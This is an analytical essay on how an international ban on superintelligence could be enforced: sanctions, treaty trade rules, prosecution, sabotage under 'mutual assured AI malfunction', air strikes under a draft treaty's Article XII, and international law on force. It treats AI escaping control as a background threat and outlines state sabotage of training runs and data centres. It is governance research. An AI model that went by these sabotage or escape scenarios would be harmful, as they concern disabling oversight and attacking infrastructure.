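In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues (2007) examined 204 cases of sanctions since the First World War. They scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sanctioning countries wanted, and again for how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the product was at least 9. Overall, 34% succeeded. The rate was 51% when the goal was modest, such as the release of a prisoner, but about 30% for major changes of policy and 21% for stopping a military adventure. Giving up superintelligence would be a major change of policy for any government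 that wanted it.

Even these figures may be too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Robert Pape (1997) reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. Pape's standard was strict, since he gave sanctions no credit for strengthening a threat of force, but his review shows how much the success rate depends on judgements about what caused each outcome.

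Counting only the sanctions that were imposed creates the opposite bias, because it leaves out the governments that the threat deterred. Suppose ten governments consider a forbidden programme, the threat of sanctions deters eight, and the other two go ahead and resist. The count would show no successes, although the policy stopped most of the programmes. Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds this pattern in the nuclear record. After the United States adopted a credible sanctions policy in the late 1970s, countries that depended on it seldom started weapons programmes. Those that did mostly had little left to lose by angering the United States. A published list of penalties, agreed before anyone breaks the ban, would therefore be more useful than a response improvised afterwards.

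Large countries are harder to deter this way. They have bigger home markets and more trading partners, and can hurt those who sanction them. When China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets in 2025, some Western carmakers had to halt production. Russia continued its war in Ukraine despite some of the heaviest sanctions ever placed on a major economy. Its economy still grew in 2023 and 2024, partly because China and India bought its oil.

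Whether sanctions work depends on rivalry as well as size. In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Daniel Drezner (1999) argues that a government concedes less when it expects more conflict with the country imposing the sanctions, because it worries that the concession will later be used against it. Allies worry less about this and concede more often, although friendly countries are slower to threaten them. Sanctions are thus likely to work better on an American ally that hosts an illegal data centre than on China, and no precedent suggests that they would work on the United States.

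The target must also believe that compliance will end the punishment. Sanctions on oil and banking helped bring Iran to the 2015 agreement, which limited its uranium enrichment. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. A government asked to dismantle its best data centres would want better assurance than Iran received, because it could not quickly rebuild them if the sanctions returned.

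### Making it costly to stay outside

Sanctions punish a country after it has defied the others. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, set out in advance how members would restrict trade with countries that didn't join. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting to them. The restrictions also covered some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could be exempted if it showed that it followed the rules anyway. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol.

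The economist Scott Barrett calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given what the others do. He thinks a lasting treaty needs this property because no world government can compel states. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he concluded that treaties dividing up the work of protecting the environment can attract many members when they add little to what countries would have done alone. When cooperation would achieve a great deal, few countries join because the temptation to let others do the work is too strong.

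Trade restrictions can change this, as Barrett (2003) explains in *Environment and Statecraft*. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that members trade the restricted goods only with each other, and outsiders only with outsiders. Let T be what a country gains from trading these goods with the whole world, m the share of the world market inside the treaty, and c the net cost of obeying the treaty. A member then gets mT − c and an outsider gets (1 − m)T, so joining pays if

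m > 1/2 + c/(2T).

If complying with a treaty costs a country a fifth of the value of its trade, it will want to join once members have more than 60% of the market, or 75% if complying costs half. Beyond this tipping point, each new member makes it more costly to stay outside, but below it members tend to leave. The Montreal Protocol therefore took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted, had ratified it.

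An AI treaty could start from a stronger position, since a handful of countries control the supply of advanced chips. MIRI's draft would largely deny chips to countries that do not join. For a country that wants AI for its hospitals and factories, T is large and c is small, so joining would be an easy choice. But c also includes what a country gives up by not building superintelligence. If a government expects superintelligence to bring it dominance, c may exceed T, and it would then have reason to stay out even if every other country had joined.

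Barrett also stresses that members must be willing to carry out the threat. In the ozone case this was in their interest, because a trade ban stopped production from moving to countries outside the treaty and protected members' manufacturers. Countries that restrict chip exports, by contrast, lose sales. The American decision to license H200 sales to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds shows how strong the temptation to sell can be, even under a policy that Washington justifies on national security grounds. A treaty could counter this temptation by sharing the losses among members, or by requiring a joint decision before any member resumed sales.

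The ozone treaty also had the advantage that chemical companies were developing substitutes, so members did not have to give up refrigeration. The nearest equivalent for AI would be systems that provide most of the expected benefits, such as new medicines, without the dangerous capabilities. The better those systems are, the lower c becomes.

### Rewards for joining

Rewards directly offset what a country gives up by joining. The parties to the Montreal Protocol set up a fund in 1990 to pay the extra costs of developing countries, which also had ten more years to comply. An AI treaty could offer members access to advanced but permitted models, a guaranteed supply of chips in monitored data centres, or a share of the profits. Most governments have no prospect of building superintelligence themselves, so such a deal may be better for them than a race.

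Access to AI models is a good reward for enforcement because the provider can withdraw it from a country that cheats, but recipients may not trust it for the same reason. After the June order to Anthropic, a foreign government would probably want copies of the models on its own soil, or a rule that only a joint body could cut it off. Copies would be harder to take back, and the government holding them might improve them secretly, so the treaty would have to give up some leverage to make the reward credible.

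Chips have already proved an uncertain reward. After the United States decided to allow sales of H200 chips to China, the Chinese government objected, which showed that a government may refuse a useful product if accepting it means depending on a rival. Offering chips is more likely to win over countries with no chip industry of their own to protect.

Security guarantees address a different motive, the fear of what an armed neighbour might do. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea to abandon a secret nuclear weapons programme, and South Korea could give way partly because an alliance with the United States and American troops protected it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but these did not oblige anyone to fight for it. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later and launched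 a full invasion in 2022. Neither case fits the United States and China, because neither country can protect the other from itself. They would need verification instead.

### Prosecuting individuals

Sanctions on a country harm many people who have no say over its AI policy. Governments could instead punish the executives and engineers who break the ban. Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, recommends studying the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Pearce reasons that treaties enforced only against states are an incomplete model for an AI ban, because companies do much of the work on AI.

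Pearce is interested in the court's principle of complementarity, under which it takes a case only if national courts are unwilling or unable to deal with it genuinely. An AI treaty could likewise leave prosecution to each member and let an international body step in when a government shielded its own developers. Pearce is also interested in the duty of members, under the court's founding treaty, to hand over suspects and evidence. This would matter for AI because a company, its staff and its data centres may all be in different countries. Pearce also worries that a developer could do forbidden work in a permissive country and profit from it elsewhere, which no single national regulator could easily uncover.

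Pearce accepts that the fit is imperfect. The ICC cannot try companies, and states are unlikely to let an international criminal court judge AI development. Pearce considers penalties like those in the European Union's AI Act more suitable. The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI. Such fines would deter a business that wants to sell in Europe, but not a state laboratory, which has no turnover.

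The ICC has no police and relies on governments to make arrests. Philippine police arrested the former president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague, although the Philippines had left the court six years earlier. Mongolia is a member and had a duty to arrest Vladimir Putin, whom the court has sought since 2023, but it let him visit and leave freely in 2024. Duterte had lost power and his successor's government had turned against him, whereas Putin still ruled a nuclear-armed neighbour on which Mongolia depended for fuel. The United States, China and Russia are not members of the court, and in 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several of its judges.

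An AI court would face the same limits. It could not arrest the director of a secret programme in a country determined to protect him. It might still deter the people he needs to hire, many of whom could find well-paid jobs elsewhere. Under a warrant that never expired, they would risk arrest if they travelled or worked abroad, or if the government protecting them lost power. This would discourage a researcher with other options more than one who believed in the project or had no choice about joining it.

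## Would sabotage or military force work, and would it be lawful?

A government that makes its own chips, can live with sanctions and protects its engineers from arrest may ignore every measure short of force. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for using force more bluntly than most. His TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and a limit on compute that governments would lower over time. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he argued, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted governments to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

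### Force that people can predict and avoid

Some of Yudkowsky's opponents treated the article as an incitement to bomb data centres. He answered them in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He argues that all law ultimately rests on force, but that in a well-run state people know the rules and can avoid the force by obeying them. For example, people who pay their taxes don't expect to be shot. He wants a ban on superintelligence to work the same way.

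Such a ban must apply everywhere, because developers could otherwise move to any country that still allowed the work. Governments must also announce in advance how they will enforce it. Yudkowsky points to wars that may have begun because a ruler misread a warning, such as Hitler's invasion of Poland and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. The force must also be easy to avoid, and he thinks it would be, since hardly anyone wants to spend billions of dollars on an illegal data centre.

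Violence by individuals meets none of these conditions. Yudkowsky considers it wrong, but he puts more weight on the argument that it would achieve nothing. If an attacker stopped one researcher, another would make the same discovery a few months later. If one company collapsed, its competitors would buy the chips. Violence also reduces public sympathy for a movement. One reader of the essay replied that states can be as arbitrary as vigilantes. Another said that successful movements tend to hide their own violence, which makes the historical record misleading. Neither reply undermines the argument that developers are replaceable.

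That argument also applies to states. An air strike on one data centre achieves little more than arson would if a hundred others are training similar models. A strike makes sense only in defence of a ban that nearly everyone already obeys, which is how Yudkowsky describes his proposal. His reasoning does not support an American attack on a Chinese project while American companies continue their own.

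### What Article XII would allow

The draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It includes this idea in Article XII, which lets a member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to start. The member needs nobody's permission, and the target need not have joined the treaty. The draft elsewhere treats anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation as aiming at superintelligence, so a secret training run just over the limit could meet the test. Only the requirement that any action be necessary and proportionate would then rule out an air strike in response.

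Before using force, members must normally try other measures, such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may skip these steps in an emergency or when time is short. Once a project needs only months to succeed, skipping them could become the usual practice, because sanctions seldom work that quickly.

A member may launch cyberattacks on the project, seize its chips, carry out military strikes on its hardware and disable facilities that directly support it. The member must limit harm to civilians and essential services where practical. It may not use the threat as a pretext for changing the target's government, taking its resources or annexing its land. As soon as security allows, it must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop when inspectors certify that the work has ended, when the target has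 handed over or destroyed its chips, or when the member itself decides that the threat has passed.

The treaty's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and reports to all members, who may respond if the attack was unjustified. If the council consisted only of the United States and China, as in MIRI's later draft, either could block a finding against itself. Members also promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows the rules, but non-parties make no such promise.

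Article XII strictly limits the aims of an attack but sets a loose standard for the evidence needed to justify one. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because of intelligence they had called credible, but the weapons it described turned out not to exist. Requiring inspectors to confirm a violation before any strike, except in an emergency, would reduce the risk of attacking on false intelligence, though it would also give the target time to move its chips.

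### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival countries will restrain one another even without signing an agreement, because any country that seems close to dominating the others through AI, or to losing control of its AI, must expect them to sabotage the project first. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It argues that MAIM is the default between great powers because data centres are easy to spy on and damage.

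The attacks would follow an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps with a chance for the target to back down after each one. Spies first find out what a rival is building. Insiders or hackers can then secretly corrupt its data or spoil its training runs. If that fails, the attacker may turn to open cyberattacks, for example on cooling systems or power plants, and then to missiles or bombs. The last step is to threaten assets unrelated to AI.

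In nuclear deterrence, incoming missiles give a country a clear event to respond to. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that AI has no such event, so a country can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) considers this about the last point at which anyone could respond. A foreign government would also struggle to see when a rival had reached this line, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the proposal understates this difficulty.

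Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that a deterrent can be vague. For example, no country has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response. But everyone would notice a blackout, whereas AI has taken over research gradually. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic came from internal data, which a rival would have had to steal.

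A government could also protect a project by putting data centres underground, spreading training over many sites or resuming a damaged run elsewhere. *Superintelligence Strategy* answers that a bunker takes a long time to build, so rivals could sabotage it during construction, and that hackers and disloyal staff could still get in afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if those methods stop working, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they think would be dangerously unstable.

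A more basic objection is that sabotage may not cost enough to deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja report it from critics who point out that a country loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack. Some simple algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose that success is worth V, the project costs K, and sabotage stops it with probability s. The country goes ahead if (1 − s)V is greater than K, so the threat deters it only if

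s > 1 − K/V.

If the prize is worth 20 times the cost of a project, sabotage has to succeed more than 95% of the time to deter it. MIRI doubts that it could. In the tabletop exercises its critique describes, American and Chinese teams often slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them. If rivals added a punishment worth nine times the project's cost, a success rate of 50% would be enough. But that punishment would have to target something other than AI, which would bring the two countries much closer to war.

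Hendrycks and Khoja think the policy is useful even when it does not deter. A country that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on protection, which raises K and slows the country's progress. If it still carries on, the others learn how determined it is. This is a reasonable defence of delay, but delay achieves less than the stalemate that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

Fear of falling behind could also lead countries to strike early. A project is easiest to destroy before its owner hardens or hides it, and the owner has reason to finish before an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. They blame this danger on the race itself and think agreed signals and better monitoring would reduce it. Rendall and colleagues suggest that political leaders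 may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make preventive war less likely, but it would also make the threat of sabotage less believable.

A treaty would solve part of this problem by setting the line in advance. MIRI recommends placing it early, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders can see a violation long before anyone builds a dangerous system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that countries could make mutual sabotage more stable by helping each side monitor and disrupt the other's projects. Rivals willing to do that would already be close to an agreement.

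### What earlier attacks achieved

Supporters of both approaches cite Iran. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, treats the American strike of June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a treaty. Several earlier attempts to stop nuclear programmes by force had mixed results.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started up. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, so Israel gained time against that route to a bomb, but the effect on Iraq's weapons programme as a whole is less clear. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used Iraqi sources to argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making material for bombs and that the attack persuaded Saddam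 Hussein to begin a much larger secret programme. Ten years later, inspectors found that this programme, which was harder to detect than the reactor, had come close to producing a weapon.

Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 seems to have worked better. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, did not retaliate and is not known to have resumed the work. Syria had depended on North Korean help and had no large nuclear industry of its own with which to rebuild. Israel also kept quiet about its role until 2018, which made it easier for President Assad not to respond. An attack under Article XII would lack this advantage, because the attacker has to explain itself in public.

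The best-known case of sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, and MIRI puts the share affected at about 11%. American officials claimed a delay of 18 months to two years. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) found little sign of such a delay in inspection data, since Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew over the same period. The worm also spread to computers around the world, which led to its discovery in June 2010. Such a covert weapon may work only once, because the target then learns how to defend itself.

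In June 2025 Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan that inspectors had never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. A preliminary American intelligence assessment, leaked within days, was that the strikes had set the nuclear programme back by a few months, while the Pentagon soon estimated one to two years. The attackers evidently did not consider the matter settled, since a new war began on 28 February 2026, and Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán* (2026) reports that the same sites were attacked again.

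Nobody outside Iran can now check how long the delay will last. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025 but have had no access to the bombed sites since. In November 2026 the IAEA could not locate 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for their two attacks, which both followed IAEA findings. An AI inspectorate would face the same suspicion if members used its reports to choose targets.

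The attacks may still have prevented an Iranian bomb. No one has reported a test, and rebuilding enrichment plants under threat of further bombing would be slow. But the attacks have left inspectors unable to see a programme they could largely see before, and the attackers had to strike again within nine months.

### Bombing a data centre

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the American military, according to BOL News' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*.

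The data centers proved fragile. Fires, failed cooling and sprinkler water damaged equipment that the explosions had missed (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*). Further strikes hit Bahrain in March and April. In September Amazon announced that it could not restore its Bahrain operation or one of its three zones in the Emirates.

Most customers, however, resumed operations in other regions using backups or data they could still copy, according to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026). An AI project could do the same if it had chips elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single disk. Developers also save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a fault. Bombing the chips and buildings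 would therefore seldom erase the progress already made.

The delay from an attack depends on how many chips survive and whether the owner can replace the rest. If an attack destroys a share f of the chips, the remainder of a training run takes 1/(1 − f) times as long, provided that the surviving chips still work together. Losing 11%, the share of centrifuges that Stuxnet affected, lengthens the run by about an eighth, and losing half doubles it. For a cluster of 10,000 H100s starting a run of 10^26 FLOP, losing 90% would raise the time from about eight months to more than six years. To cause a delay this long, an attacker would have to find nearly all the chips and stop the owner from buying more. Force therefore works best alongside a strict embargo, since a rich country could otherwise replace its losses. Bombers also could not target a hidden site small enough for inspectors to miss.

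Potential targets also learned from the attacks to protect themselves. The Emirates are revising plans for a huge AI campus and may scatter its facilities, put some underground and use blast-resistant construction, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. A state that expected an attack under Article XII would take such precautions from the start.

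### The legal ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The two main exceptions are self-defence under Article 51 and force that the Security Council authorises to deal with a threat to the peace.

The legal ban on force can cover cyberattacks as well as air strikes. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an influential guide to the law of cyberwarfare written by international lawyers, treats Stuxnet as a use of force because it destroyed equipment. The lawyers disagreed about whether it was serious enough to count as an armed attack. Quietly corrupting a rival's training data would probably not count as force, though it could still be an unlawful interference in another state's affairs.

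The reference to threats matters for Yudkowsky's proposal, which depends on announcing the response in advance. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. Governments therefore need a legal basis for a strike before they can lawfully threaten one.

Article XII invokes self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read these words literally, but others, along with many Western governments, also accept defence against an imminent attack. They often cite a dispute from 1837, when British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state argued that such action was lawful only if the need for it was instant and overwhelming and left no time to deliberate.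 Few states accept a right to attack a danger that is still developing. When Israel claimed self-defence for its attack on Osirak, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

Building superintelligence fits this law badly. A developer may intend no harm, and if its AI escapes control, the resulting attack would not be an act of the state in the usual sense. Imminence would also be hard to show, since the disaster might be years away when a government detects an illegal training run. Article XII applies when an actor "imminently intends" to begin forbidden work, but the law requires an imminent attack.

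The best argument for allowing force before an attack is imminent is that the imminence requirement exists to make states wait only as long as waiting is safe. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that lawyers should also consider how probable and severe an attack would be, and whether the victim would get another chance to prevent it. If nobody can stop a superintelligence once it exists, the last chance to stop it comes before anyone builds it. This argument is serious, but it depends on a prediction that experts dispute. It would also let each government decide for itself when a rival's research had become intolerable, and a similar argument could have justified attacking almost any country's early nuclear programme.

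Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that an attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that norms will adapt as governments understand the danger. International law does change with what states do and accept, but powerful states often act without changing the rule. For example, the United States told the Security Council that its June 2025 strikes on Iran were collective self-defence on behalf of Israel, while China and Russia condemned them.

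### Can a treaty permit an attack?

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot impose duties on a country that has not agreed to it. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's duties under the Charter prevail over its other agreements. Article XII therefore could not make it lawful to bomb a non-party. It could only commit the treaty's members not to retaliate or complain, which would have political value but would not bind the target or any other outsider.

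Using force against a member of an AI treaty could arguably be lawful, because states can consent to foreign military action on their territory. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether such advance consent still counts if the current government objects. A country that had properly withdrawn from an AI treaty would be in the same legal position as one that never joined.

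The Security Council offers a firmer legal basis. It can act against any threat to the peace, so it would not have to decide whether a training run was an armed attack or when disaster would follow. It can also bind countries that have not signed a treaty. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could declare the development of superintelligence a threat to the peace, impose the treaty's main limits on every state and authorise force against any that broke them.

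Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If those five shared the fear on which the draft treaty depends, they could use this route to enforce a ban lawfully on almost any other country, but not on one another or on an ally that one of them chose to protect. Governments sometimes act without authorisation and still win broad approval. An independent commission judged NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo "illegal but legitimate". A coalition enforcing an AI ban might hope for the same verdict but could not count on it.

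Even in a lawful war, attackers may strike only objects that contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive. A secret military laboratory would be a fairly easy case. A commercial data centre would be harder, because it may run a banned project while also storing a hospital's records. The strikes on Amazon interrupted banking and payments, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). The draft treaty would reduce this problem by moving AI chips into declared facilities, but a government planning to cheat would have good reason to mix them with ordinary servers.

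### When the target has nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies attacked. Yudkowsky considers a harder case in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, in which North Korea, with perhaps 50 warheads, builds a secret data centre from stolen chips. He would have diplomats explain that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea closes it. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because it would not survive retaliation. He would accept that risk because he thinks letting the site operate endangers all life on Earth.

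Recent wars partly support his judgement about retaliation. In May 2025 India and Pakistan bombed each other for four days and then agreed to a ceasefire. Ukraine attacked Russian nuclear-capable bombers on their airfields a few weeks later, and Iran has fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. None of these attacks led to a nuclear response. But they did not threaten to take away something the target saw as its only protection against domination, and a government racing for superintelligence might see its project that way.

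Great powers have been more cautious with each other. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before the first Chinese test in 1964, and the Soviet Union considered it in 1969, when China had few weapons, but neither attacked. Today the United States and China have the leading AI projects, and both have large nuclear arsenals. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so even sabotage could be extremely risky. They suggest that Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

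A rough calculation shows how much depends on the target. Let a be the probability that a project would cause human extinction if left alone, s the probability that a strike would prevent this, n the probability that the strike would start a nuclear war, and h the harm of that war as a fraction of the harm of extinction. Ignoring other costs, a strike reduces the expected harm if

a × s > n × h.

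Suppose that s is 50% and h is 0.2. If the risk of nuclear war is 2%, as it might be with a small nuclear power, the strike is worthwhile once a exceeds 0.8%. If the risk is 25%, a has to exceed 10%. A government that put a at 3% would attack in the first case but not in the second, while someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would attack in both. These numbers are invented, and no government could estimate the real ones well in a crisis, but the example shows why people who agree about nuclear risk can still disagree completely about a strike.

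*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research centre CNAS, recommends that American officials work through a scenario to learn when and how they could halt a Chinese AGI project. This is more about winning a race than enforcing a ban. If the Chinese government learned of such plans, it would have reason to hide its data centres or prepare to attack American ones.

Other researchers propose ways to make attacks less tempting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) looks for ways the United States could show rivals that it will not use powerful AI to dominate them, including limits built into hardware and rules that require its models to respect other countries' sovereignty. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing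 Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose protecting America's AI industry well enough to survive an attack and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons.

Hardening data centres against attack could calm a crisis, because a country that can survive a first strike has less need to rush. It would also make a ban harder to enforce. If the United States and China both hardened their data centres, neither could easily stop the other from breaking an agreement. To keep military enforcement possible, each would have to leave its own data centres open to attack by the other.

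## Could enforcement do more harm than it prevents?

A ban could do harm even if no one used military force to enforce it. It might leave superintelligence to the least scrupulous governments, expand state surveillance or delay cures. Any effective ban would cause some of these harms, while others would result only from poor design.

### Leaving the field to cheats

Some critics of Yudkowsky's proposal think a treaty that governments could evade would be worse than none. The developers most worried about AI would obey it, while governments that break agreements when it suits them would keep developing AI in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. A dictatorship would then be more likely to build the first superintelligence. If it kept control of the system, these critics argue, the result could be worse than extinction.

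Supporters reply that cheats would make slow progress. They would need many chips, which other governments can trace. They would also lose the help that followers now get from leaders, because the leaders would no longer be making new advances to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this help as a spread of ideas that closes about a tenth of the gap between leader and follower each month.

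How long an incomplete ban delays dangerous AI development depends on who stays outside it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not try to stop anyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

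Some simple algebra shows when the leaks would outweigh the benefits. Let R be the probability of catastrophe without a ban, counting permanent tyranny as a catastrophe. Let E be the probability if the ban holds until people are ready to build superintelligence, and S the probability if a cheat builds it first. If a cheat has a chance c of getting there before the ban ends, the ban lowers the risk when

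cS + (1 − c)E < R, so c < (R − E)/(S − E).

Suppose that R is 20% and E is 5%. Even if a successful cheat were certain to cause catastrophe, the ban would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a cheat succeeding was below about 16%. If R were only 6%, that limit would fall to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the objection is strong for someone who thinks that today's developers are fairly safe or that delay would achieve little, and much weaker for someone who thinks the open race is very dangerous.

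No treaty can rule out secret projects, so part of this objection applies to any ban. A bad treaty could also give legal protection to the kind of project the ban's critics fear most. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a national security exemption would push AI work from civilian companies into the military, where there may be less democratic oversight and less competent work on alignment.

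### Surveillance and concentrated power

Stricter inspection makes cheating harder, but it also gives governments more power over people. The best-known argument for accepting such power comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers the possibility that technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He argues that states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from preparing an act of mass destruction, and that no institution can reliably stop states from endangering one another.

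To show what closing the first gap might take, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries. Some people would use it even if they were certain to be caught, so the police would have to stop them beforehand. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts officers, who can send a drone or a police unit. At about $140 per person a year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1% of its economic output.

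Bostrom does not recommend building such a system and leaves open whether it would do more good than harm. He concedes that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow alternatives. But he doubts that governments could safely wait for a clear danger before building it, because that would take years. They could prepare it and leave it mostly unused, although a later government might find it too tempting not to use.

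A ban on superintelligence would need far less surveillance than this as long as dangerous training takes thousands of chips. Inspectors could concentrate on data centres, chip factories and a few thousand specialists. If research made such training possible on a home computer, inspectors would need something closer to the Panopticon, so the limits on research in MIRI's draft also help protect privacy.

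Critics doubt that the powers would stay so limited. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which are conditions that might make harm possible later. Governments can stop when they have dealt with a threat, but they can always find more risks to control. They might restrict AI chips first, then algorithms, and eventually what universities teach. Hobson and Corry also fear that a "global security elite" would present the interests of dominant states as those of humanity. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the danger of measures against extinction doing more harm than good, and calls for such measures to be judged more democratically.

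Repression might even drive some people to do what it is supposed to prevent. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* names this possibility after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who is persecuted during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and an embittered individual cannot build superintelligence alone while it requires a large data centre. The concern is more relevant to the researchers whom inspectors would rely on as informants, because fewer of them would want to help enforce a ban that treated them as suspects.

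Ćirković proposes mapping how technologies depend on one another, so that governments can find the dangerous branches early and leave the rest alone. This resembles a ban on precursor capabilities and has the same weakness. The map would have to show which AI methods lead to superintelligence, and researchers don't know that yet.

The MIRI drafters accept that their agreement could help authoritarian governments, but argue that an AI race would concentrate power more. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. Rendall and colleagues describe how a state that won the race could replace a world of rival powers with a hierarchy under its control.

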